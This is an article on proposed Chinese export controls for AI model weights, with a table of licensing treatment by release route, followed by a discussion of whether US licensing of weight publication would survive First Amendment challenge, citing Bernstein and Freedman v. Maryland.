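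The consequences depend on how a model goes abroad, as the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). This table shows the proposed treatment of a model that meets one of the conditions.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it as a service, for example through an API | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, but granted automatically |
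| The developer licenses the weights to a foreign company | Licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights as open source | Licence needed, but granted automatically |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence would let open releases continue while giving the government a record of each one. It would also give officials a system they could tighten if they later decided that some weights were too dangerous or valuable to publish.

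The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the controls as unsettled. One part has been in force since 16 October, and it requires Chinese companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes questions about exports made without a contract, which may include open-source releases.

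### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts there are especially suspicious of rules that make people get the government's permission before they publish.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code. A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they decided it.

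Weights are harder to classify. People write source code for other people to read, while weights are more like object code in that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights to share their results and let others check them, and a model's main product is language. According to Harvard Law Review, free-speech values also underlie the export exception for widely disseminated software. It notes that a company suing over the June order argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", a category that US sanctions law protects.

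Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. That is sensible even for someone who doubts that weights are speech, because a court that decided they are could strike down a system without those protections.

The 1965 Supreme Court decision *Freedman v. Maryland* shows what such protections could involve. The court required states that licensed films to decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge if they wanted to ban one, and prove their case. The June order met none of those standards. Commerce sent it as a confidential letter that took effect immediately and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. The order restricted access to a hosted model, so it didn't test whether the government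 can stop someone from publishing weights.

Courts usually prefer to punish harmful speech after publication, when a judge can see what it was. Punishment after release works much less well for weights, because a penalty can't bring back the copies. Supporters of licensing can therefore argue that only review before release could prevent the harm. But the government could use the same argument to delay a model indefinitely. One way to limit that risk would be to give the government a fixed period for testing, such as the 20 business days in the EU's Code, and require it to go to court for more time.
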